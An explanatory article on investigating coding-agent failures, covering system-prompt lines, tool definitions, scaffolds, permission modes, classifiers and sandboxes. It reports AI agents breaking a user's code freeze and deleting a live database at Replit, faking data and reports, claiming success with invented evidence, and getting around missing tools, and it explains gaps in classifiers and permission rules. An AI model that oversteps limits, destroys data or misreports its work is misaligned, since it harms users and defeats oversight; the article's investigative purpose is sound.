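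The command deletes whole lines, however, so it could also remove an unrelated rule on the same line as a goblin sentence. In the copy that Docs.rs hosts, each goblin sentence is its own bullet point, so no other rule is lost. The bullet before the first, on matching tone to the model's personality, and the bullet after the second, on giving an update every 30 seconds, both survive. The passages that Gizmodo quoted from OpenAI's own file have the same text before each goblin sentence and the same line breaks, which is good evidence that the offshoot hasn't altered this part.

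A slightly broader filter that deleted every line mentioning a supernatural creature would also have removed an unrelated instruction. Elsewhere in the file, OpenAI tells the model to check that its answer addresses the newest request and "not an older ghost still lingering in the thread". Without that check, the model might answer older requests instead.

A fair comparison runs OpenAI's command twice, once as written and once without the deletion step, so that both sessions load their instructions in the same way. The instructions that the command uses have a friendly personality written into them, with "wry humor" and a "vivid inner life". The same file also contains a template with a blank for the personality, which can be filled with the friendly text, a pragmatic one or nothing. If someone's ordinary Codex session uses the pragmatic text, comparing it with a session started by the command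 changes the personality as well as the goblin lines, and a playful personality could easily produce more mentions of goblins by itself.

An outsider could then run the same set of tasks many times with both versions and count the creatures mentioned in the output. OpenAI's account includes no such counts for Codex, so it isn't clear how well the two lines work.

### A trained habit behind a line in the prompt

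The ablation can show what the goblin lines do, but not where the habit came from. OpenAI could investigate that because it has the training data and can see how people use its products.

OpenAI first looked into the matter after releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that most mentions of "goblin" came from Nerdy, a personality that ChatGPT users could choose at the time and that had its own system prompt. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

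Those figures link the goblins to the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the goblins appeared in responses without it and needed another explanation. The passages OpenAI quotes from the prompt ask for playful language and an enthusiasm for science, and don't mention creatures.

OpenAI found one in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and an automatic score rewards some of them. The company compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same tasks. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the creature answers in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as training went on, goblins became more common in samples without the prompt too, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks that some of the model's answers then became training examples, which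 strengthened the habit further. It found many goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which explains the odd list in the Codex prompt. (Most of the frogs, it says, were legitimate.)

Later events distinguish the prompt's effect from the training's quite well. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. So the Nerdy prompt made the habit much stronger, but the habit could also appear without it. OpenAI employees noticed the mentions of goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added the two lines to suppress them.

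A prompt can therefore hide a tendency the model acquired in training. The bare model might mention goblins much more often than Codex does, which could lead a tester to conclude wrongly that Codex users see them all the time. Conversely, if an outsider rebuilds a product with an old copy of its prompt, and the vendor has since dropped a line that suppressed some behaviour, the reconstruction will show that behaviour less often than the product does.

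A prohibition in a prompt shows only that somebody at the company saw the behaviour or worried about it, perhaps in an earlier model. *What We Can All Learn from the Claude Code Source* (2026) treats one prohibition as evidence of a past problem. The line, from the version of the prompt for Anthropic's employees, forbids the model to claim that all tests pass when some have failed. The goblin case makes this kind of inference more plausible. The absence of a prohibition shows even less than its presence. When Claude Code moved from version 1.x to 2.0, its system prompt lost 26 lines and gained 7, and *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* suggests that training had made some of the old fixes unnecessary.

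A model called through an API without a system prompt may still receive hidden instructions. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, with no system prompt, and got the right answer. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it still gave the date, in French. OpenAI must therefore have supplied the date somewhere he couldn't see. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what looked like the full hidden prompt, which included an instruction to answer with a verbosity of 3 out of 10. Willison couldn't confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate. If it was, anyone using GPT-5 through the API to study why an agent's answers were so short would have been testing OpenAI's instruction along with the model.

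Outsiders can easily blame the wrong line of a system prompt, even when the vendor has published a copy. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing antisemitic posts. Willison's best guess at the cause was a published instruction that Grok shouldn't shy away from politically incorrect claims. The developer Ian Bicking objected that a small prompt change doesn't push other models into racism, so the model must be part of the explanation. xAI later blamed different wording, about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, which had never appeared in the prompts it published. Ablating the published copy could have tested Willison's guess, but it couldn't have found the line xAI blamed.

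### Anthropic's length limits

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added an instruction that looks much more reasonable to Claude Code's system prompt to make replies shorter. The instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no regressions in its evaluations. Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March, mostly because of two other changes, to the effort setting and to the handling of earlier reasoning. While investigating those complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent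 drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after adding it.

The source code that leaked on 31 March already contained this instruction, word for word, but only in a branch for Anthropic's employees. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* shows it there under the name "Numeric Length Anchors", and *What We Can All Learn from the Claude Code Source* described the same limits on 1 April. In principle, anyone could have added the sentence to a reconstruction and tested it two weeks before Anthropic gave it to the public. But blaming it for the complaints of March would have been wrong, because the public didn't have it yet.

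The leaked code may also help explain why the internal tests found nothing. In employees' prompts, the section on communication began with a reminder that the model is "writing for a person, not logging to a console". The public version of that section included the instruction "Be extra concise", and another public-only line called for short and concise responses. If those differences remained in April, staff tried the word limits alongside advice about writing clearly, while users got them on top of two other instructions to be brief. Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation, but it does say that the word-limit instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", and that more of its staff will now use the exact public build.

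### What the 3 per cent leaves out

The 3 per cent drop is the only figure Anthropic gives for the effect of this line, and people have drawn broader conclusions from it than it supports. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports "a 3% quality drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7". Anthropic reported the drop on one unnamed evaluation from a broader set, and it doesn't give the results of the others. The more evaluations a company runs, the more likely one is to show a drop by chance, although chance is a less likely explanation here because both models got worse.

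It also isn't clear whether 3 per cent means percentage points or a share of the original score, how many tasks the evaluation contained, or how often Anthropic ran it. These details matter because small differences are hard to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude solves 80 per cent of tasks without the instruction and 77 per cent with it. An outsider would need about 2,900 independent attempts with each prompt to have a good chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance. Running both prompts on the same tasks can reduce this number, but a user who tried ten tasks before and after 16 April would have learned almost nothing about the effect.

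The figure also doesn't show which half of the instruction made the code worse. The 25-word limit applies while the agent is working, so it might stop the model from writing out a plan between steps. The 100-word limit applies after the work is finished, so it is harder to see how it could affect the code. Anthropic doesn't report testing the two limits separately. It lists Sonnet 4.6 among the affected models but gives no number for it. An average over an evaluation also can't show whether the instruction caused a particular user's failure, which might have happened anyway.

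InfoQ also relays a Reddit user's claim that verbosity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user quotes the words "short and concise", which match the older line for the public in the leaked source. Both claims may well be true, since Anthropic could have removed the word limits and left this older instruction to be brief. The user also wrote a script that reminded the model to avoid five kinds of mistake before it edited files, and reported better results. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is weak because the script added several new instructions at once and never removed the line in question.

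### Experiments that change the prompt and keep the model

Published experiments on coding agents give more detail than Anthropic does, but they usually change a whole prompt or a file of project rules rather than one line.

*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex on 500 programming tasks that need more than a small repair in one project. It used the same version of Codex and the same model, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, with two different prompts. One was Codex's default, and the other explicitly encouraged the model to use web search as part of its coding work.

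| Type of task | Default prompt | Prompt that encourages search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixes that need information from other projects | 46.23% | 55.17% |
| Fixes that need scientific or engineering knowledge | 41.67% | 61.11% |
| Updates after a change in outside software | 44.38% | 48.59% |
| Building a project from a written description | 61.64% | 61.74% |
| Average | 48.48% | 56.65% |

The figures are the share of tasks solved, except for the last type of task, where they are the average share of tests passed. The gains are largest where outside information ought to help, and almost zero where the description already contains what the agent needs. This makes it more plausible that the encouragement to search caused the improvement. But the largest gain comes from only 72 tasks, of which Codex solved 30 with one prompt and 44 with the other. And because the two prompts differ as a whole,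 we can't tell from the experiment which sentences mattered.

An average gain of eight points is large compared with the effect of replacing the entire scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds each. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Scaffolds may matter more to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 than these gaps suggest, because both models solved at least 95 per cent of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a difference to appear. On the 51 tasks that the benchmark classes as hard, Inkling solved 32 in one scaffold and 21 in another. An evaluation that is too easy can also hide the effect of a bad line in the system prompt.

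The wording of a user's request can affect an agent's behaviour as much as the vendor's prompt does. *RealSWE* (2026) replaced the original problem statements of 381 benchmark tasks with more realistic user requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate fell from 53.9 to 45.9 per cent, with a steeper drop for bug fixes than for new features. An outsider who tidies up a user's message before rerunning it may therefore fail to reproduce the failure.

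Project rule files can change what a coding agent does without much changing how many tasks it solves. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested several agents with and without such files and found no significant improvement in the share of tasks solved. But the recorded sessions showed that the agents followed the instructions, and that they tested their work and explored the project more thoroughly as a result. When reproducing a failure, the behaviour usually matters more than the score. If the complaint is that an agent deletes tests, an investigator should count deleted tests, because the success rate could stay the same even if deletions doubled.

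*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) deals with two problems that any such experiment faces. The first is that an agent can find and read a rule file in the project even if the scaffold doesn't inject it, so the study deletes the file in every condition and supplies its contents only where the condition calls for them. The second is that an ordinary significance test may find no difference simply because there were too few tasks, so the study also uses equivalence testing. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose the largest difference they are willing to ignore, say two points, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Anthropic's report that weeks of testing showed no regressions would be much more informative if it stated how large a drop those tests could have ruled out.

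## Tool definitions, and how the same model acts differently with different tools

A copy of the system prompt leaves out the tool definitions, which in Claude Code 2.0 were about five times as long as the prompt. The definitions limit what the model can request, so a reconstruction with the wrong definitions can make the reported failure impossible, or allow failures that couldn't happen in the product.

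### The parts of a definition

An invented tool for working with a database might have the following definition. (SQL is the language in which most databases take instructions.)

```json
{
  "name": "query_database",
  "description": "Runs one SQL statement on the project's database.
     Use this tool, never the command line, for database work.
     Before deleting rows, count them and ask the user to confirm.",
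  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "sql":      { "type": "string" },
      "database": { "type": "string",
                    "enum": ["test", "live"],
                    "description": "Defaults to test" }
    },
    "required": ["sql"]
  }
}
```

The model requests a tool by writing its name, and the scaffold uses that name to find the code to run. Names can be misleading, as with `query_database`, which sounds like a tool for looking things up, but this one can also delete rows.

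The schema, from `input_schema` on, lists the parameters. The model must supply `sql` and may choose `test` or `live` for `database`. A scaffold that checks requests against this schema would reject a database called `backup`, but it would accept `DELETE FROM customers`, which empties the customer table, because that is a valid string.

According to the schema, the tool uses the test database unless the model chooses otherwise. If a programmer had accidentally made `live` the default in the tool's code, the model could follow the definition exactly and still delete live data. An outsider with only a perfect copy of the definition could not find that bug.

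Only the first sentence of the main description explains what the tool does. The other two are rules of behaviour, which most people would look for in the system prompt. Suppose the agent deletes rows without asking, and an investigator has the system prompt but not the tool definitions. They would find no instruction to ask first and might criticise the vendor for leaving it out, when in fact the model had ignored it. If they then rebuilt the agent from the system prompt alone, the model would be working without the rule and might delete rows more often than it does in the product. (The rule is only text, so it can't force the model to wait for the user. That takes permission logic.)

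Scaffolds also put tool descriptions in different places. According to Rombaut, some send them to the model's API as separate schemas, while others write them into the system prompt or use their own text format. A copied prompt with no tools in it may therefore still be intact.

What a tool returns also affects how the model acts. Agentless, one of the scaffolds in Rombaut's comparison, gives Anthropic's models an editing tool that always returns "File is successfully edited", whatever edit the model requested. The scaffold extracts the edits and applies them later. An outsider who replaced this with a working tool would give the model error messages it never receives in Agentless. It is probably easier to make the opposite mistake and replace a working tool with one that always reports success. If a rebuilt `query_database` always returns "done", the model isn't told that its statement deleted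 41,000 rows, and that information might have made it stop and warn the user.

### One request, three sets of tools

In another invented example, the owner of the web shop writes, "Yesterday's import created duplicate customers, please remove them."

If the model has only a general command line, it first has to work out how to connect to the database. It might search the project's files for an address and a password, then write a command or a short script that contains the SQL. It could connect to the live database because it found those details first. It could misplace a quotation mark and change what the machine runs. And because a command line gives access to everything the user's account can reach, it could delete a backup file to free disk space.

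If the model has only `query_database`, the tool's code connects to the database, so the model doesn't need a password. It normally can't touch files outside the database either. It can still choose `live` when it should have chosen `test`, skip the confirmation, or write a condition that matches too many rows, such as one that treats all customers with the same surname as duplicates.

If the model has only a tool for reading, it can list the duplicates and suggest a statement for the user to run. It can't delete anything if the code or the database account prevents it, but if the only protection is the word "read-only" in the tool's description, a deletion may well go through. The model might still pick out the wrong customers, or falsely report that it has removed them. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents had claimed success with made-up evidence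 in 26 per cent of their failed runs.

Suppose the product had a command line and the agent emptied the customer table. An outsider who tests the model with the read-only tool, perhaps to be safe, won't see a deletion however many times they run the test, and will learn nothing about the product. If the product had only `query_database` and the outsider substituted a command line, the model might delete data using a password it found in a file, which it couldn't have done in the product. To test safely, it is better to keep the original definition and have the tool's code act on a disposable copy of the database.

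An outsider also needs the complete set of tools. An agent with a read-only database tool and a command line can still delete rows through the latter. This combination is likely, because Rombaut finds that every scaffold that lets the model choose its actions also lets it run commands.

### Tool lists that change

The number of tools in a scaffold is a poor guide to what the agent can do. In Rombaut's comparison, mini-swe-agent reads, searches, edits and runs code with a single command-line tool. Moatless Tools has 37 tools, including at least six for searching, and a typical session uses about 15 of them.

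The list of tools can change, which matters for a reconstruction. SWE-agent has three tools by default and up to 35 with optional bundles. Prometheus gives the model five file tools for editing code, but only a tool for running commands for checking a fix. Codex rebuilds its list before every request to the model, so anything the user connects during a session can appear in it. Codex also has a tool for requesting wider permissions and, like Claude Code, lets the model search for more tools.

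To explain a deletion, an investigator needs the tool list from the request that led to it. Changing the model can also change the tools. OpenCode, for example, chooses between two editing tools based on the model.

In AutoCodeRover, even a trace of the tool calls can be ambiguous. The model that searches the code describes each lookup in ordinary language, and a second model call turns that description into a structured request. If the request contains the wrong name, either call could have introduced the error.

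### Different tools with the same abilities

The three database examples differ in what the model is able to do. Tools can also change a model's behaviour when its abilities stay the same. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tested this with three models and six sets of tools. Their baseline was a command line. Four of the other sets added something to it:

- small tools for searching, viewing and editing files
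- a search tool that takes questions in ordinary language
- a tool for recording hypotheses about the bug
- a notepad

The last set replaced the command line with Python code that the model writes and the scaffold runs.

The researchers took care not to give any set of tools an unfair advantage. The search tool, for example, is a second agent that runs on the same model and uses ordinary search commands, with no special index of the code. The researchers also inspected 100 Python actions that models took, and found that 97 had a command-line equivalent and the other three were broken code.

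Each model tried to fix 65 bugs, ten times with each set of tools, for a total of 11,700 attempts. Each model's success rate was similar across tool sets, but how consistently it succeeded, which files it read and how many steps it took differed.

Xu and colleagues measure consistency as the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If *c* out of *n* attempts succeeded, they estimate it as C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the number of ways to pick *k* successful attempts divided by the number of ways to pick any *k* attempts. A task that an agent solves in nine of ten attempts scores 0.9 when *k* is 1, 0.5 when *k* is 5, and 0.1 when *k* is 9. High values of *k* reveal occasional failures that an average would hide, and these are often the ones users report.

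Adding the small file tools to the command line had these effects:

| Model | Nine attempts all succeed | Steps per attempt | Input tokens per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 2.0% → 9.4% | 64 → 43 | 980,000 → 662,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% → 28.0% | 56 → 59 | 950,000 → 1,141,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% → 28.3% | 74 → 80 | 2,140,000 → 2,576,000 |

The paper's headline figure, a 4.7-fold improvement in consistency, comes from the first row and is for Qwen, the weakest model, which started from a very low base. With 30 attempts per task instead of ten, Qwen improved from 2.7 to 8.7 per cent, or about 3.2-fold. The gains for Kimi and Claude are much smaller.

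The same tools also cut Qwen's steps by a third but increased Claude's by 8 per cent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how each model uses a command line. Claude tends to combine several operations in one command, and the small tools split them up. An outsider therefore can't use an experiment on a cheap open model to settle how a change of tools would affect the model in the product.

The types of error changed too. With only a command line, Qwen made an average of 3.11 mistakes per attempt in interacting with the machine, compared with 0.35 for Kimi and 0.54 for Claude. The small tools reduced Qwen's broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per attempt and almost eliminated its malformed commands. But actions aimed at the wrong target, such as a file that doesn't exist or the wrong folder, rose from 0.52 to 0.97. The researchers suggest that the stricter tools report mistakes that the command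 line let pass unnoticed, which may be right. Either way, a tool that prevents malformed commands can still accept a well-formed command aimed at the wrong place, which is more dangerous in a database than a malformed one.

The other tools had narrower effects. With the search tool, all three models found more relevant files but also read more irrelevant ones. The paper's abstract gives an increase of more than 11 per cent in relevant files, which fits Qwen and Claude, but Kimi's works out at just under 10 per cent. Python reduced the number of steps by about 40 per cent for Qwen, 28 for Kimi and 31 for Claude, although the abstract gives 41.6 per cent. These reductions aren't very reliable, since Qwen averaged 77 steps with the plain command line in this comparison and 64 in the one with the file tools. Python also made Claude less likely to rewrite the same file several times before running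 it.

The notepad and the hypothesis tool made little difference, mostly because the models used them to write down reasoning they would have produced anyway. Lacking the definition of a simple tool like these probably won't spoil an outsider's reconstruction.

Xu and colleagues deliberately matched the agents' abilities, so their study can't show what happens when one agent can delete rows and another can't. It does show that copying a product's abilities isn't enough to copy its behaviour.

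### Three scaffolds crossed with seven models

Real scaffolds differ in their prompts and context handling as well as their tools. To find out how much the whole scaffold matters, researchers have to vary it while keeping the model the same. Rombaut objected that Majgaonkar and colleagues changed the scaffold and the model at once, for example by comparing OpenHands running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Prometheus running DeepSeek-V3.

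Zhao and colleagues avoided this by collecting runs of seven models in each of three scaffolds. The runs use tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. MiniSWE is a lightweight scaffold, OpenHands has a wide range of tools, and Terminus2 lets the model work in a terminal session. The table shows the share of tasks each combination of model and scaffold solved.

| Model | MiniSWE | OpenHands | Terminus2 |
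| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 45% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Devstral 2 | 36% | 31% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 35% | 43% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 33% | 31% | 33% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 31% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 30% | 40% |

Gemini and GPT-5 are level in Terminus2, but the MiniSWE column alone would make Gemini look much worse. Each figure comes from one run on each of about 89 tasks and has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Most of the smaller differences could therefore be chance, but Gemini's 21-point range is hard to explain by chance.

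If Gemini fails a task in MiniSWE but solves it in Terminus2, and GPT-5 solves it in MiniSWE, then changing either the model or the scaffold would have prevented Gemini's failure. It therefore makes little sense to ask which one was to blame, but an investigator can still ask which changes would have prevented the failure and how much money or effort each would take.

Zhao and colleagues describe their comparison as observational, and about 71 per cent of the runs came from an earlier public collection. They also excluded 1,197 runs that crashed or never finished, mostly because of problems with the infrastructure or the scaffold. Excluding them was reasonable for a study of agents' decisions, but it removed many of the failures most clearly caused by the scaffold.

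Human annotators identified the error that decided the outcome of each of the 1,184 remaining failed runs, working from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. They classed 57.9 per cent of these errors as epistemic, meaning that the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. In another 32.8 per cent the agent lacked the knowledge or skill, and in 9.4 per cent the environment was the problem. Epistemic errors were the most common kind in all 21 combinations, accounting for 44 to 80 per cent of the errors in each.

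The scaffold seems to affect how often epistemic errors happen, even though the model does the misreading. Their share for Claude Sonnet 4 was 57 per cent in OpenHands and 80 per cent in Terminus2. One run of GPT-5 in Terminus2 suggests how. At step 2 the model tried to move into the project's repository, but the command didn't take it there and printed nothing. The model assumed it had arrived, built a website in the wrong folder, and got no error until step 23, when git reported that there was no repository. If the tool had returned the current folder with every result, the model might have noticed at step 3.

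The delay in that run was longer than usual, but some delay is normal. Half of the failed runs had gone wrong by step 7, and the first visible sign typically came around step 16. An investigator who examines only the last few tool calls before a deletion may therefore miss the earlier tool result that misled the model.

### Whether better models make the scaffold matter less

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, argue that the model matters much more than the scaffold and that differences between scaffolds shrink as models improve. They analysed 9,374 recorded attempts by 19 agents at the 500 bug-fixing tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands's solve rate was 19.4 percentage points higher than SWE-agent's. The gap was 3.8 points with Claude 4 Sonnet, and they report a gap of 0.9 points with Claude Opus 4.5.

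The decline is less smooth than these three numbers suggest. The last gap is between OpenHands and a different scaffold, Sonar. And with Claude 4 Sonnet, a scaffold called EPAM-AI solved 10.2 points more than SWE-agent. Taking the widest gap for each model gives 19.4, 10.2 and 0.9, which is still a clear decline, though it rests on two or three scaffolds per model. (Opus 4.5 is now several releases old, so the gap could be even smaller with current models.)

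The study's other evidence is that scaffolds running the same model increasingly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Two scaffolds agreed on 71 per cent of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on 93 per cent with Opus 4.5. Higher success rates explain part of the increase, because two agents that each solve nearly 80 per cent of the tasks will often agree by chance. At the success rates in the study, agents whose results were independent would agree on about 49 per cent of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 67 per cent with Opus 4.5. The rest of the increase seems real.

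Zhao and colleagues' results don't fit the pattern well. GPT-5's success rate varied by 11 points between scaffolds, while the weaker Qwen3 Coder's varied by only 2. The difficulty of the tasks may explain the disagreement. Opus 4.5 solved almost 80 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, and no agent solved 11 per cent of the tasks, so a scaffold could make little difference. No combination of model and scaffold solved even half of the Terminal-Bench tasks. If scaffolds matter less mainly when the tasks are easy for the model, the gap between scaffolds could widen again when people give better models harder tasks.

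Even if the gap in success rates does disappear, a difference in rare harmful actions could remain. An agent that fixes the bug but also deletes an unrelated file can still pass the tests, and Mehtiyev and Assunção would count that as a success. They also had only one attempt per task. Suppose, for illustration, that one scaffold leads to a destructive action in 1 run out of 1,000 and another in 1 out of 10,000. In 500 runs of each, we would most likely see no destructive actions from either and miss the tenfold difference in risk.

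Better models would plausibly narrow this difference too. They make fewer low-level mistakes, as Xu and colleagues' error counts show, and some deletions probably start with the same false assumptions that make agents fail ordinary tasks. If a model rarely tries to delete the wrong thing, what the scaffold allows matters less.

This argument only covers how often the model requests a harmful action. Whether the request can do damage depends on the tools, and even a better model can't delete anything with a read-only tool. But a stronger model may be better at getting around a missing tool, for example by finding a password and writing its own script.

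Scaffolds can also change how a model works without much effect on how often it succeeds. Claude 4 Sonnet ran about as many checks per attempt in SWE-agent (18.2) as in OpenHands (20.0), but it wrote more scripts to reproduce the bug in SWE-agent and searched more in OpenHands. If one of those scripts had wiped a database in SWE-agent, trying to reproduce the failure in OpenHands would have given the model fewer chances to repeat the mistake.

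An outsider investigating a complaint that an agent with a strong model now solves fewer routine tasks can reasonably start with a substitute scaffold, because the choice of scaffold may lower the score by only a point or two. If the agent is instead reported to have deleted something, they need the original tools, or at least tools that can do the same damage and return the same results.

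## Permission logic, and the database deletions at Replit and PocketOS

Whether a tool call takes effect depends on the permission logic, any sandbox around the command, and what the outside service accepts. At Replit in July 2025 and at PocketOS in April 2026, a coding agent destroyed a customer's live data, and none of these stopped it. Both customers then published messages in which the agent admitted to breaking its instructions. To assess those messages as evidence, an investigator has to know which of the instructions code enforced.

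### From tool call to action

Suppose the web shop's agent, while tidying up, requests a command that deletes a folder of old exports inside the project. The folder was there before the session started, and there is no other copy. In Claude Code, the result depends first on the permission mode, which determines what the agent can do without asking. Anthropic documents six modes:

| Permission mode | What happens to the deletion |
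| --- | --- |
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | It runs, because this mode approves common file commands inside the project |
| Plan | A classifier normally reviews it; if auto mode isn't available, Claude Code asks the user |
| Auto | A classifier reviews it, and by default blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses it, unless the user has set a rule that allows it |
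| Bypass permissions | It runs |

Every row has the same model, prompt and tool call. Users can switch modes during a session with a keyboard shortcut, so someone who remembers the starting mode may still be wrong about which mode was active during the deletion.

Automated reruns can easily end up in the wrong permission mode. In recent versions of Claude Code, if a script starts a run without choosing a mode, the run uses Manual mode. Nobody is there to answer approval requests, so Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. A hundred such runs could contain no deletions even if the model requested one in every run.

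Users and companies can also write their own rules, which Anthropic divides into deny, ask and allow. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first one that matches. If one rule denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service, a harmless command that lists files there won't run, even if another rule allows it. Customers can add hooks, which are scripts that check a tool call before Claude Code applies the rules. A hook can refuse a call, but Anthropic says that a call approved by a hook is still subject to the deny and ask rules.

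Some deny rules change what the model receives. If a rule names a whole tool, Claude Code removes that tool from the model's context. If the rule covers only certain uses, such as commands that begin with `rm`, the model still has the tool, but Claude Code refuses those uses. An outsider who leaves out the customer's deny rules may therefore give the model a tool it didn't have in the original session.

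If a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves an allow rule in a settings file and applies it in later sessions in the same project. A command may therefore run because of an approval the user gave weeks ago and has forgotten, so an investigator should ask for the settings file. If the user refuses a command and types a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and continues working. A refusal without a comment usually stops the model.

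In auto mode, most tool calls that do more than read files or edit the project go to a second model, the classifier. When Claude Code sends the classifier's request itself, it includes the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and most earlier tool calls, but leaves out the tool results. Anthropic does this so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the decision directly. But the classifier may then lack information the working model has, such as a listing showing which database is live.

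According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the editor's classifier can read files on the user's machine before it decides, such as a script the command would run. It uses small models on Cursor's servers, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with Claude Haiku as a fallback, so nobody can recreate it from the installed editor's files. Both companies warn that their classifiers make mistakes. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, so a long session can have different safeguards at its end than at its start.

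A sandbox restricts what a command can reach once it runs. Cursor's sandbox restricts network access and prevents changes to most files outside the project, but it doesn't protect the project itself, where commands can change files. *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation*, a complaint on Cursor's user forum, reports that after an update to Cursor 2.5, the agent ran `git reset` and `git checkout` without the confirmation dialog that used to appear. Both commands can discard unsaved changes. The user had chosen to run commands automatically in the sandbox and hadn't put either command on the list of approved commands.

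The user reported a bug, but the behaviour fits Cursor's description of that mode, which automatically runs any command that can run inside the sandbox. Either way, an update had removed a safeguard the user relied on. Someone trying to reproduce a loss of work in version 2.4 would need to know about that dialog.

The last layer is outside the product. When a command contacts a hosting company, the company's server checks the token sent with the request, a string that works much like a password. If the token permits deletion, the server can delete the data, regardless of the model's instructions or what the customer thought the token was for.

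### Rules in text and rules in code

Anthropic states, "Permission rules are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model." Instructions in a prompt or CLAUDE.md influence what the model tries to do, but they don't change what Claude Code allows.

Classifiers fall between prompt instructions and rules enforced by code. Cursor's users can write instructions for its classifier in plain English, such as one requiring approval before every AWS command. The classifier can misread these instructions, just as any model can misread a prompt. But the classifier is separate from the model working on the task, and Cursor's code acts on the classifier's decision.

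In Claude Code's auto mode, if a user types "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block a push. The restriction lasts until the user lifts it, even if the working model decides that a condition for lifting it has been met. The classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation at each check, not by looking up a stored rule, so the restriction can disappear if the scaffold shortens a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic tells users who need a hard guarantee to add a deny rule.

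Most of these rules are missing from a copy of the system prompt:

| Rule | What applies it | In a copy of the system prompt? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor's standing instruction | The model doing the work | Yes, unless it is in a tool definition |
| A project rule or a message from the user | The same model, and sometimes a classifier | Usually not |
| An instruction for the classifier | A second model, with code acting on its decision | No |
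| A deny rule | Code that compares the tool call with a pattern | No |
| A sandbox limit | The user's operating system | Only if the vendor describes it there |
| The permissions of a token | The outside service | No |

In Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes finding a tool called `create_memory` in Windsurf's system prompt. He had to test the product to learn that the tool ran without the user's approval.

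### The code freeze at Replit

Replit Agent builds applications from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent more than a week building an application with it and posted about his experience. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) recounts his posts in order. He was delighted at first. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, but said he wasn't angry. The next day he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports. Then it deleted his database, although he had told it not to change any code without permission.

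Lemkin wanted a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the code. Software teams often enforce a freeze by making the server that holds the code refuse changes. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the conversation. On 20 July he concluded that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze in vibe coding apps like Replit", and he said that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he had posted this. (Vibe coding means making software by telling an AI what you want.)

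That second violation is the closest thing to a rerun in Lemkin's account. The user, the product and the kind of instruction were the same, which makes the first violation look less like a fluke. Replit broke the freeze again, but Lemkin didn't report a second deletion. He did find that Replit couldn't guarantee to run a unit test, a small automatic check of the code, without deleting a database.

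Lemkin also said that he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". He was probably talking about invented data, not about the deletion, because in The Register's account the quotation follows a description of a database that the agent had filled with 4,000 fictional people. Repeating an instruction may make a model more likely to follow it, but it doesn't add any code that would stop the model if it doesn't follow the instruction.

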